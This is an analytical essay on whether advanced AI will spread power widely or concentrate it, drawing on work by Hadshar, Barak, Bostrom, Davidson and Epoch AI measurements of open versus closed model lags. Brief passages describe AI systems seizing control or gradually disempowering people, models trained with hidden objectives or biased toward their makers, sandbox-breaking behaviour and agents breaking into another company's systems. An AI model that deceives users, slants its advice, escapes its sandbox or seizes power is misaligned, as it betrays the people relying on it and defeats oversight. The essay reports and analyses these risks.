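# Widely shared choice or control by a few: which future advanced AI makes more likely

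## The two futures and how to compare them

Artificial intelligence may come to do most of the work people are now paid to do, along with much of the work of governing, policing and fighting. Writers on AI governance and political economy tend to describe one of two outcomes for who would then hold wealth and power. In a distributed future, many independent actors hold enough resources and rights to decide how they live and to trade on their own terms. In a concentrated future, a few people or organisations control most resources or make nearly all important decisions. How likely each future is and how good it would be are separate questions, so someone can dread concentration and still think it improbable.

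Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, wrote *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile for readers choosing which global problem to work on. She worries that a small number of people could come to make all the important decisions about the future. Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful in *Liberalism Forever*. They define liberalism as "market economies governed democratically" and argue that pessimists underrate the institutions that have steered liberal societies past crises predicted earlier.

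### Owning and deciding

Markets and democracy usually travel together in such discussions, but they answer separate questions. One is who holds resources, the other is who makes decisions, and every combination of the two is possible:

- In Norway many people own property and every adult citizen has a vote. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, give it one of the three highest democracy scores in the world.
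- In the Gulf monarchies many citizens are well off and have very little say in government. Hadshar used the Gulf as an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, and added that large numbers of migrant workers there have very limited rights, so "rich citizens without a say" describes only part of the population.
- *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a future in which a few immortal trillionaires control most resources, while everyone else lives like kings on a sliver of redistribution. If everyone else also elects a government that can tax the trillionaires, then few own and many decide.
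- In Equatorial Guinea oil supplies around 90% of state revenue, on Hadshar's rough figure, and the ruling family runs the state as its personal wealth. Few own, and the same few decide.

A democracy could slide into the Gulf pattern without abolishing any of its institutions. In Hadshar's sketch of how this might happen in the United States, elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates. These groups rely on AI systems from large technology companies, and the systems favour candidates friendly to those companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best handouts wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The voters are comfortable, but they don't really hold resources either, since whoever pays the handouts can stop.

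A distributed future also requires that many people hold both resources and rights, while concentration of either is enough for a concentrated future. Three of the four combinations therefore count as concentrated if taken far enough. The trillionaires are an awkward case, because everyone else might have *enough* to live and trade as they please even though the few have *most*. It still makes sense to call that world concentrated, since the trillionaires choose what happens to most of what exists. But it is far milder than Equatorial Guinea, provided nobody can take away everyone else's share.

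Two in-between outcomes come up repeatedly. One is many owners under a single ruler, where millions of people run firms and trade freely but none of them can remove the person at the top. Daily life might look distributed either way, but power is shared only if owners can enforce claims against the ruler. If they can't, they keep their property only as long as the ruler allows it.

The other is a handful of rival states or companies. Hadshar agreed with her interviewer that power could be intolerably concentrated even if several AI companies stayed evenly matched, because their executives could still decide everything between them. Rivalry does help outsiders, who may be able to move or to play one power against another, and Hadshar credits rival powers with much of the fall of both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. A deal among the rivals would cancel this benefit. She raises the possibility,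 without claiming it is technically certain, that AI systems could enforce such a deal forever, with each power keeping its share.

### How few, and by when

"Few" needs a number and a date before anyone can compare likelihoods. Suppose one forecaster gives concentration a 5% chance and another gives it 60%. They may agree entirely, if the 5% is for ten people by 2040 and the 60% is for a thousand people by 2100. A claim precise enough to compare has roughly this form: at date *t*, the *n* largest actors of some kind control at least a share *s* of the world's resources. (One can say the same of important decisions, though nobody has a good way to count those.)

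For a given date and kind of actor, the probability cannot fall as *n* grows, because whenever the ten largest hold half of everything, so do the hundred largest. It also cannot rise as *s* grows. An arrangement is at least as likely to arise at some point before 2100 as before 2040. But it could be less likely to still exist in 2100 than to have arisen by either date, unless it has become practically impossible to reverse, which writers on the subject call lock-in.

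The kind of actor matters as much as the number. According to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, which uses projections from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the top five economies generate more than 55% of world output. So if we count countries as actors and set *n* to five and *s* to one half, the world is already concentrated. This isn't the concentration people fear, because nobody commands the American economy the way a chief executive commands a firm. A country counts as one actor only to the extent that someone can direct what its people own.

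In Hadshar's baseline, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. All three claims still hold in newer data, with one small correction.

In Voronoi's figures, the United States accounts for $31.8 trillion of a projected $123.6 trillion in world GDP in 2026, or 25.7%, at market exchange rates. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, China's economy is the largest, ahead of the United States by 11.7 trillion international dollars (Statistics Times, 2026).

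Hadshar's example of a large company is Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion was about 0.6% of a world output of $110 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion, which makes the same revenue slightly under 0.6%, and a company would need revenue of about $1.2 trillion to reach 1%. These percentages overstate Walmart's share, because revenue includes what a shop pays for the goods it resells, while output statistics count only the value a firm adds. Even measured by revenue, a company of Walmart's size would have to multiply its share more than eightyfold to reach half of world output.

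Power over decisions is less widely shared than output. Nord and colleagues count a country as an electoral democracy when it has free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, real competition between parties, reasonably free speech and media, and elected officials who hold power. At the end of 2025, 2.2 billion people, or 26% of the world, lived in countries that met this standard, including 0.6 billion in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures also constrain the executive. The other 6 billion lived in autocracies. Twenty years earlier, the world's population was split evenly between democracies and autocracies. Much of the democratic decline since then depends on how India is classified, and Nord and colleagues count it as an autocracy, but the direction is clear enough. Advanced AI had little to do with it.

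### What AI would change, and who would control it

Four terms recur in the arguments about what happens next.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. It matters for power because it turns money into labour very quickly. A billionaire today has to find, persuade and manage skilled people. With AGI, as Hadshar describes it, the billionaire can instead buy more computing power and run more copies of the AI.

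Full automation goes further. Machines can do all work, including physical work, so human labour no longer limits production. The gap between the two stages could be long. Hadshar cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that all jobs would be automated only by 2116. Because the survey is old, the gap between these dates is more informative than either date. During that gap, manual workers might even gain leverage, since their labour would be the scarce input.

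An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Better systems do better research, which produces even better systems. If this feedback loop is strong, which is disputed, whoever starts it first could pull far ahead of everyone else.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its makers or users intend, whether or not those goals are good. A perfectly aligned army of machines could therefore help a would-be dictator seize power.

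Most writing on concentration of power assumes that alignment more or less works and asks which people are in control. If alignment fails, the few in control might not be human. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself rules that country, and warns that concentration of power in one or the other could be the default path. Hadshar limits her profile to human rulers for simplicity, but she told her interviewer that she doesn't consider the distinction between human and AI rulers very important, since much the same mechanisms lead to either.

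Control by AI systems need not mean control by a few. Power could drift to a very large population of them, a process some researchers call gradual disempowerment. It might then be spread widely among machines, with most people having no say. The comparison here is about whether many *people* will hold resources and rights, so that outcome has to count as a loss, even though nobody in particular took over.

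### Three routes, and four reasons for doubt

Hadshar describes three ways power could become concentrated. A small group might seize an existing institution, using AI to replace the people whose cooperation a coup has always required. Economic forces might make some actors so rich that they can bypass governments, or make governments independent of their citizens' work and taxes. Most people might also lose the ability to understand what is happening and act on it together, which she calls epistemic interference. She expects these routes to combine. Money buys influence over what people hear, confused people are slow to resist a seizure of power, and control of a government brings both money and control of information.

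She also gives four reasons why power might stay distributed:

- AI might not become that powerful. There could be a low ceiling on abilities such as persuasion or AI research.
- In particular, the feedback from automated AI research might be weak, so that no developer gets and keeps a large lead.
- Ordinary politics might cope. Voters, courts, media and existing elites would fight to keep what they have, and regulation could redistribute the gains and prevent the misuse of large AI workforces.
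- People might distrust AI. If they suspect that it is misaligned, they will deploy less of it, and anyone planning a coup has to worry that the machines will turn on the plotters.

These differ a lot in strength. The low ceiling already looks doubtful for persuasion, since a UK government study found AI models more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers. Weak feedback would rule out the scenarios in which one company gets far ahead of the rest, but not all the others. For example, a head of state could buy military AI from several evenly matched suppliers and have every system trained to obey him personally. Distrust helps only while it lasts, and people will still deploy a misaligned system if it seems trustworthy.

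That leaves politics, which seems the most substantial of the four. Almost everyone stands to lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now. But Hadshar says they will resist if they can tell what is happening, and epistemic interference matters mainly because it makes it harder for them to tell.

### Interference with what people can know

Hadshar calls this the least studied of her routes, and she doubts it would produce extreme concentration on its own. The mechanisms range from accidents to deliberate campaigns.

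If technology changes much faster than it does today, people may be unable to follow it unaided, and could lose their say in it without anyone intending that. AI could help them keep up, but companies and armies have stronger incentives to build AI for research, commerce and war than for public understanding, so the helpful tools might arrive late. Companies and governments also have reasons to hide what their systems can do, which makes the problem worse. Some of those reasons are legitimate, since it is hard to describe a capability to the public without leaking it to a rival.

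Access to understanding is also unequal. Governments and large technology companies hold far more data than anyone else, and they can run their best models privately before releasing them, or without releasing them at all. Today a rich person who wants a hard question answered pays people who work at human speed. With AI, the same money could buy millions of fast copies working on the question at once. This would matter even if nobody lied, because some actors would see much further ahead than the rest.

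Biased AI advisers are the part of the argument most specific to AI. People may increasingly learn about the world through AI systems that search, select and summarise for them. The company that built such a system might train it to favour the company's interests, either deliberately or by accident because nobody checked the training for bias. In a scenario invented by Hadshar, a president proposes to block the merger of two AI companies that would together control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Economic models that run on one company's technology forecast collapse if the merger fails. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers, most of which are cheaper versions of the two companies' own products, and hear a persuasive case that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal fails, and there is no scandal because less advanced models cannot detect the bias.

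Manipulation campaigns are at the deliberate end. Hadshar imagines AI tailoring lobbying to each member of Congress, with offers of money and superhuman help in the next election. She cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as a cruder precedent, an overt attempt to make an AI system follow a political agenda.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, put the sceptical case well. People have long worried about misinformation. Hugo Mercier and co-authors found that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to persuade of falsehoods than these worries suggest. The public also doesn't trust AI much, so someone who asks ChatGPT about its maker, OpenAI, probably expects a slanted answer.

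Hadshar concedes part of this. She expects AI to make truth-seeking easier and better by default, and she says that it could all turn out fine. But she replies that news habits will change, that people once had equally good reasons to dismiss whatever they read on the internet, and that the volume of material will force people to use AI as a filter whether they trust it or not. She also seems right that very blatant bias is fairly safe, because people would stop using the systems. Moderate bias is more dangerous because it can tilt what users believe without driving them away. A slant in the tools that journalists or Supreme Court staff use could also do more damage than the same slant in a consumer chatbot.

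The disagreement comes down to whether public understanding has to be good in absolute terms or relative to that of the powerful. Good absolute understanding may be enough to notice an open power grab. A voter needn't outthink an AI company to see that a merger would give it 60% of the country's computing power, as long as the figure is public. When someone is actively hiding what they do, relative ability matters, and the gap Hadshar expects is a real problem. Elites face a similar problem, because those involved in a deal may find it hard to tell ordinary collusion from a deal that would permanently end their influence, particularly when the people proposing it offer them a share.

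Interference also takes time. A sudden intelligence explosion would leave little opportunity to reshape what millions of people believe, so this route matters more if AI progress is gradual. This makes slow progress less reassuring, although it also gives people longer to notice the interference.

Nearly all of this is argument, with little evidence yet. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, but those objectives were basic and easy to detect. Biased advisers still look like the most plausible mechanism on the list, since they require only a small number of suppliers and some carelessness, not a conspiracy. The obvious defence is to have more suppliers. Someone who can ask rival companies' systems the same question will catch a bias that favours one company, but not one that favours the whole industry. To catch that, people would need advisers from outside the industry, such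 as open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them. These advisers would have to be good enough to spot what the leading systems leave out.

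## Who has access to the best AI models

How widely people share power may depend on how hard the decisive technology is to make. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945), Orwell argued that expensive or complicated weapons generally favour despotism, while cheap and simple ones give ordinary people a chance. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because workshops almost anywhere could produce a musket. Rifles were harder to make, but scores of countries could produce them, and they were cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Tanks, battleships and bombers had the opposite effect. Orwell counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. Because perhaps only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, he expected two or three superstates to leave each other alone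 and rule everyone else.

AI is hard to classify under this rule because it has features of both kinds of weapon. A leading model is expensive to build, like a battleship, because training it takes an enormous data centre. But the result is a file, which is easier to smuggle than a rifle, and the developer can publish it as an open-weight model. Access therefore depends on the cost of building the best model, how long everyone else has to wait for something as good, and how much of it they can afford to run.

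### How far behind the open models are

The most direct measure of how widely access is spread is how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026. Its earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

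Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number (150 for OpenAI's GPT-5). For each day in the period, the researchers take the best open-weight model available and find the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. This standard is generous, because an open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamples of the benchmark scores. If its actual score must be higher, the lag grows to six months.

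Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the stricter standard works. It came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores about 159.4. That left Kimi K2.6 nearly eight points behind, close to the average gap for the period.

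Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates some models because developers can tune them to particular benchmarks. Open-weight models also tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. Leading companies don't always release their best models, so a four-month lag behind the best released model could mean a much longer lag behind the best model that exists.

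*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found a similar figure. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then was well ahead of both.

Among dangerous capabilities, researchers have measured open models' lag behind closed ones most carefully for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, has the most detailed measurements. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also tested models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would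 take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on these networks as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, and when a model got stuck, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. A bigger problem is that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had ever observed, so matching the February models is weak evidence about how soon anyone will match these two. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI testing, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest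 closed American models.

More recent results fall in the same range. An entry dated 16 October 2026 in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in hacking. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, open models trailed by about seven months. These tests differ from the earlier ones, so the numbers don't show that the gap is widening again.

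All of these lags measure how long ago closed models passed the level that open models have now reached, because nobody can know yet when open models will reach the level of today's closed ones. The lags also depend on a few companies continuing to publish their models. The strongest open models in Epoch AI's table for early 2026 come from three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Alibaba, also Chinese, has published many models, but it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an online service. If the other three did the same with their new models, the lag would grow by a month every month, however well their engineers understood the technology.

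### How often the lead changes hands

Rival companies can also overtake a leader without publishing anything. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

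These figures count models, so a company that beats its own record adds to the turnover. Epoch AI lists the record-setters among reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Four in a row came from OpenAI, starting with o3 in April 2025 and ending with a model released that October. The lead still changes often between companies. Globaia, which presents Epoch AI's data, counts 12 such changes since GPT-4, roughly one every three or four months.

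The record is fairly strong evidence against the idea that whoever is ahead at some moment stays ahead. It is much weaker evidence for a future in which control is widely shared. Every record-holder named here is American, and a lead that passes among a few companies helps outsiders only if those companies compete to serve them. One would also expect to see short leads if several companies were each holding something back and released it when a rival forced them to.

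### What a given capability costs

Prices for a fixed level of capability have fallen quickly. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

DeepSeek's model cost about 1/45 as much as a model released five months earlier. That comparison uses advertised prices and only tasks that both models always solve, which are likely to be the easier ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did worse on the simulated company network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new. Some of the saving therefore reflects a weaker product. But the drop in price is consistent with Epoch AI's finding in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics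 card matched the performance of the best models within a year or less.

The computation used for training shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, or 86 times fewer, for Kimi K2.5 half a year later, and the two models have almost the same score. However, the Grok estimate is speculative, and Grok 4 took a lot of computation for its score. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison. It scores slightly higher than Kimi K2.5 and, on another speculative estimate, took about 11 times as much computation. Even with a factor of 11, organisations far poorer than OpenAI can afford to train a model with a similar score a few months later.

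### What the leaders keep

So far, AI looks more like a technology that many people can use than one that a few control. One reason this could change is that the cost of building the most advanced model is rising. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 24 times as much computation to train as GPT-4 had two years earlier.

In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, doubts that AI will by itself follow the path of computers from large, expensive machines to small, cheap ones. In the 1960s, computers came from companies such as IBM, and many on the left saw them as instruments of the military. Californian hobbyists of the 1970s believed that small, cheap computers could decentralise power, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer. But according to scaling laws, AI systems become more intelligent by using more computing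 power, data and energy, so they keep moving into larger data centres. The few parties that can afford these data centres might then capture all the economic value that AI generates.

The best AI models are getting more expensive while last year's best are getting cheaper, so AI is moving into larger data centres and onto home computers at the same time. Falling prices help someone who needs competent legal advice from an AI, but they may not help at all if that person's opponent has a better AI adviser.

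Spending more on running a model can also make it more capable. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they could handle. With two million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, it could handle tasks that would take 10.5 hours. Even if everyone had access to the same model, someone who could spend five times as much on using it would therefore be better equipped.

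In 2026 the leading companies also began to reserve some abilities for selected users. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in a programme called Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix bugs before any public release. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in turning flaws into working attacks. OpenAI later reserved the strongest abilities of GPT-6 Astra for selected users as well.

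Anthropic has narrowed its restrictions since April. On 9 June it released Fable to ordinary subscribers, which gave them the capabilities of Mythos, according to *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* (Bonifacic, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest versions, dated 9 November, as one underlying model at one price. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos.

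The safeguards stop Fable from doing penetration tests (trial attacks to find a system's weak points), writing attack code or helping with most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic reports about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version.

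For most purposes, a small business can use the same model as a large corporation, and the public waited about two months for it. Access is therefore much closer to being widely shared than hoarded. But customers of a closed model don't control it. Anthropic decides which laboratories count as legitimate, and it can change the terms. AISI points out that users can depend on an open model as a base because no provider can alter or withdraw it.

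Restricted releases may also slow down developers who are trying to catch up. One way to catch up is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Anthropic complains that others do this to Claude without permission. If only a few verified organisations can see a model's best outputs, imitators have less to train on.

### When a few months matter

Whether a lag of several months is short depends on how fast models improve. In the Lyptus Research study, the time horizon for hacking has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, or about one doubling.

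If the lag is *L* months and the doubling time is *D* months, the leader's horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's. Suppose the leader can handle tasks of three hours, roughly the level of the best models in the study, and the lag stays at 5.7 months:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Follower's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (hypothetical) | 1.2 times | about 2 hours 33 minutes |
| 9.8 months (trend since 2019) | 1.5 times | about 2 hours |
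| 5.7 months (trend since 2024) | 2 times | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 1 month (hypothetical) | 52 times | about 3.5 minutes |

When progress is slow, someone whose model is 5.7 months behind has a slightly worse version of the same tool. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled every month, that person could automate only a few minutes of work, while someone with the leading model could automate an afternoon's work.

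A leader's power depends not only on the ratio of horizons but also on how long it needs to turn its advantage into something lasting. A company that needs two years to take over an industry will face rivals with today's best abilities long before it finishes, while one that needs three months will finish before rivals have those abilities. Faster progress hurts followers because it widens the gap in ability and probably also shortens the time the leader needs.

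The example assumes a fixed lag, so it may understate how far followers would fall behind. In an intelligence explosion, the number of months by which they trail could also grow. The record since 2023 can't rule this out, because people still directed most AI research during that period.

### Whether wide access would be stable

Some people think that if developers keep releasing open models that lag only briefly behind the best ones, wide access would undermine itself by giving too many people the means to do enormous harm.

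The best-known version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from his 2019 paper of that name. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely, unless the world acquires much stronger preventive policing and global governance than it has now. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far most have been useful or mixed, but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Deterrence and ordinary policing would fail there, because among billions of people a few would want to use one.

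Orwell saw the same possibility. He recalled a rumour from before Hiroshima that a lone madman in a laboratory might soon be able to blow up civilisation. He thought that if the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, it might have brought back barbarism or ended the centralised police state.

AI could make the problem worse than a single cheap weapon would. A rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but nobody knows in advance how much power an owner would get from an AI that can invent weapons or build a better AI. A balance among many owners could therefore collapse whenever one of them made a discovery. Defenders would have to be ready in every field because an attacker needs only one gap. Preventing such discoveries might require watching every laboratory and data centre, and whoever did the watching would hold the kind of power that wide access was meant to prevent. Letting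 everyone have weaker AI while one party keeps the strongest for protection doesn't obviously help, because a system that can stop any dangerous project can probably stop any political opponent too.

This argument is about systems much more capable than today's open models, so someone can accept it and still favour publishing current ones. Its weakest step is the assumption that attackers gain more from AI than defenders do.

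Barak disputes that step for cybersecurity in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay about ways the arrival of AGI could go badly. Software is insecure largely because companies earn money from new features, while bugs often hurt other people. If writing code becomes almost free, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs. Hospitals and city halls that cannot pay for security staff could have AI agents install updates and watch their networks day and night. In the long run, AI might help prove mathematically that important programs are free of certain kinds of flaws. Barak concludes that AI will help defenders more than attackers, though he expects attackers to adopt it earlier.

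There is some evidence that the defence is working. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Disclosure usually means that someone is repairing the flaw. Open models have also helped. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

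Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, claims that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

Mozilla has spent the year using successive Claude models to find and fix bugs in its Firefox browser, and says that each round has left fewer and subtler ones. But in October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working one-click attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This seems to support both Barak and Papadatos, because defenders can find flaws first, but attackers can still exploit them if the fixes are slow to reach users.

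According to AISI, the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. Those with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Abilities then spread in stages, and this arrangement might work for a long time. But someone has to decide who the defenders are, and nobody can undo an open release that turns out to be a mistake.

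Barak is less confident about biological weapons. An attacker with good advice still needs materials, manufacturing and distribution, but many people may be able to get the materials for a biological weapon. Because open models keep improving, he doesn't expect restrictions on what models will answer to hold forever. He would use the delay these restrictions provide to screen orders for synthetic DNA, detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines faster.

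He also suggests a more general reason for optimism. If intelligence scales with computing power, and well-meaning actors have much more of it than malicious ones, many kinds of conflict could come to favour defence. This is plausible, but it relies on an unequal distribution of computing power. The argument is compatible with a distributed future only if the well-meaning actors are many, independent, and able to defend themselves against each other.

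### What could offset the pull of scale

Barak accepts scaling laws but denies that they determine who benefits. People, institutions and legislators can trade some efficiency for individual autonomy, and he thinks they should not let any single party, including an AI, monopolize intelligence. He wants companies to keep releasing their best models widely, with strong monitoring. He argues that a North Korean intelligence officer who risks only a refusal might as well try an American model, but one who fears detection will hesitate. Barak also wants legislatures, courts, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI so that they can check a government that uses it.

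He argues against reserving powerful models for government or internal use, because these are the riskiest uses. He says a developer that trusts a model enough to let it train its own successor should be able to make it safe enough for the public.

These proposals would help, but monitoring works only for models that stay on the developer's own computers, so Barak's kind of wide access still leaves a few companies in control of the supply. Scaling also favours large data centres without anyone having to choose them, whereas his remedies require legislators and companies to act, some against their own short-term interests.

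Barak himself describes how political failure could restrict access to the best models. In his scenario, people blame AI for job losses, opposition slows the construction of data centres, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their most lucrative clients. Then terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government panics and bars new models from general release, leaving the best ones for national security and the companies' own AI research. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme.

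American policy has not gone in this direction for open models so far. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and reportedly leaves open ones out. But Barak's scenario looks like the easiest way access could become concentrated. It would take one frightening incident in America and a decision by the few Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models to stop doing so, without any company needing a runaway lead.

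## Whether one company or country could outgrow the rest of the world

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary for the debate about runaway leads. Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic government, a dictator or an AI. He says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

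Bostrom thought a fairly short head start could be enough for one project to outgrow the rest. In one of his examples, AI takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, and one project is six months ahead of the next. Progress is slow for the first nine months, then very fast for the last three, once the system does most of the work of improving itself. The leader has strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the fast phase.

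In a 2008 debate with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress would be spread across many actors. He sees intelligence as a large collection of tools and pieces of knowledge. Different teams discover these, sell them and copy each other, so a project that relies only on its own discoveries has to outpace everyone else combined. On this view, the world economy might grow extremely fast, but most of it would grow together.

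A leader wouldn't necessarily have to fight anyone. It could simply grow until everyone else's output hardly mattered.

### How long outgrowing the world takes

Suppose an actor starts with a share *s* of world output and grows at a yearly rate *g*, while the rest of the world grows at *h*. After *t* years the actor produces *s*(1 + *g*)^*t* and everyone else produces (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*)^*t*, counting world output at the start as 1. The actor reaches half of world output when the two amounts are equal, which happens after

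*t* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / (ln(1 + *g*) − ln(1 + *h*)) years.

If the leader grows at 50% a year and everyone else at 5%, the leader's output rises by a factor of about 1.43 a year relative to the rest:

| | Firm starting at 1% | Country starting at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Share after one year | 1.4% | 32% |
| Share after two years | 2.0% | 40% |
| Time to reach half | 12.9 years | 3.1 years |
| Growth needed to reach half in two years | 945% a year | 82% a year |
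| Growth needed to reach half in one year | about 10,300% a year | 215% a year |

The firm's column assumes a generous starting point, since no company has 1% of world output today. Young companies often grow by 50% a year, but this one would have to keep growing that fast when it was already a third of the world economy.

These results change a lot if the lead lasts only a year or two. The firm ends up with 2% of world output, which is very large for a company but far short of half. The country ends up with 40%, and together with a few allies it could pass half. If everyone then grows at the same rate, the country keeps its 40%, so even a temporary lead can change the balance of power for a long time. If the others catch up by copying, its share falls.

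A leader therefore has to grow faster than the rest of the world for several years, or so much faster that a year or two is enough.

### Growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), researcher Tom Davidson describes how the gap between a leading country and the rest could widen without any special effort by the leader. He assumes AGI that can do physical as well as cognitive work. Today a country can't turn extra output directly into extra workers. After AGI it could, by building more computers and robots, whose output would be used to build still more machines. This feedback loop, along with existing ones, could make growth superexponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

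In his simplest model the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Output follows *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is initial output and *k* is a constant. Under ordinary exponential growth, by contrast, an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate.

If two countries follow the same accelerating growth path, one that starts 50% larger could come to produce over 99% of their combined output. At 3% growth, the larger country is about 14 years ahead, and it keeps that 14-year lead as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, so the larger country produces 128 times as much as the smaller one.

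Davidson calls the analysis speculative and says he holds its conclusions tentatively. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, and he deliberately leaves out military intervention. He then considers four objections.

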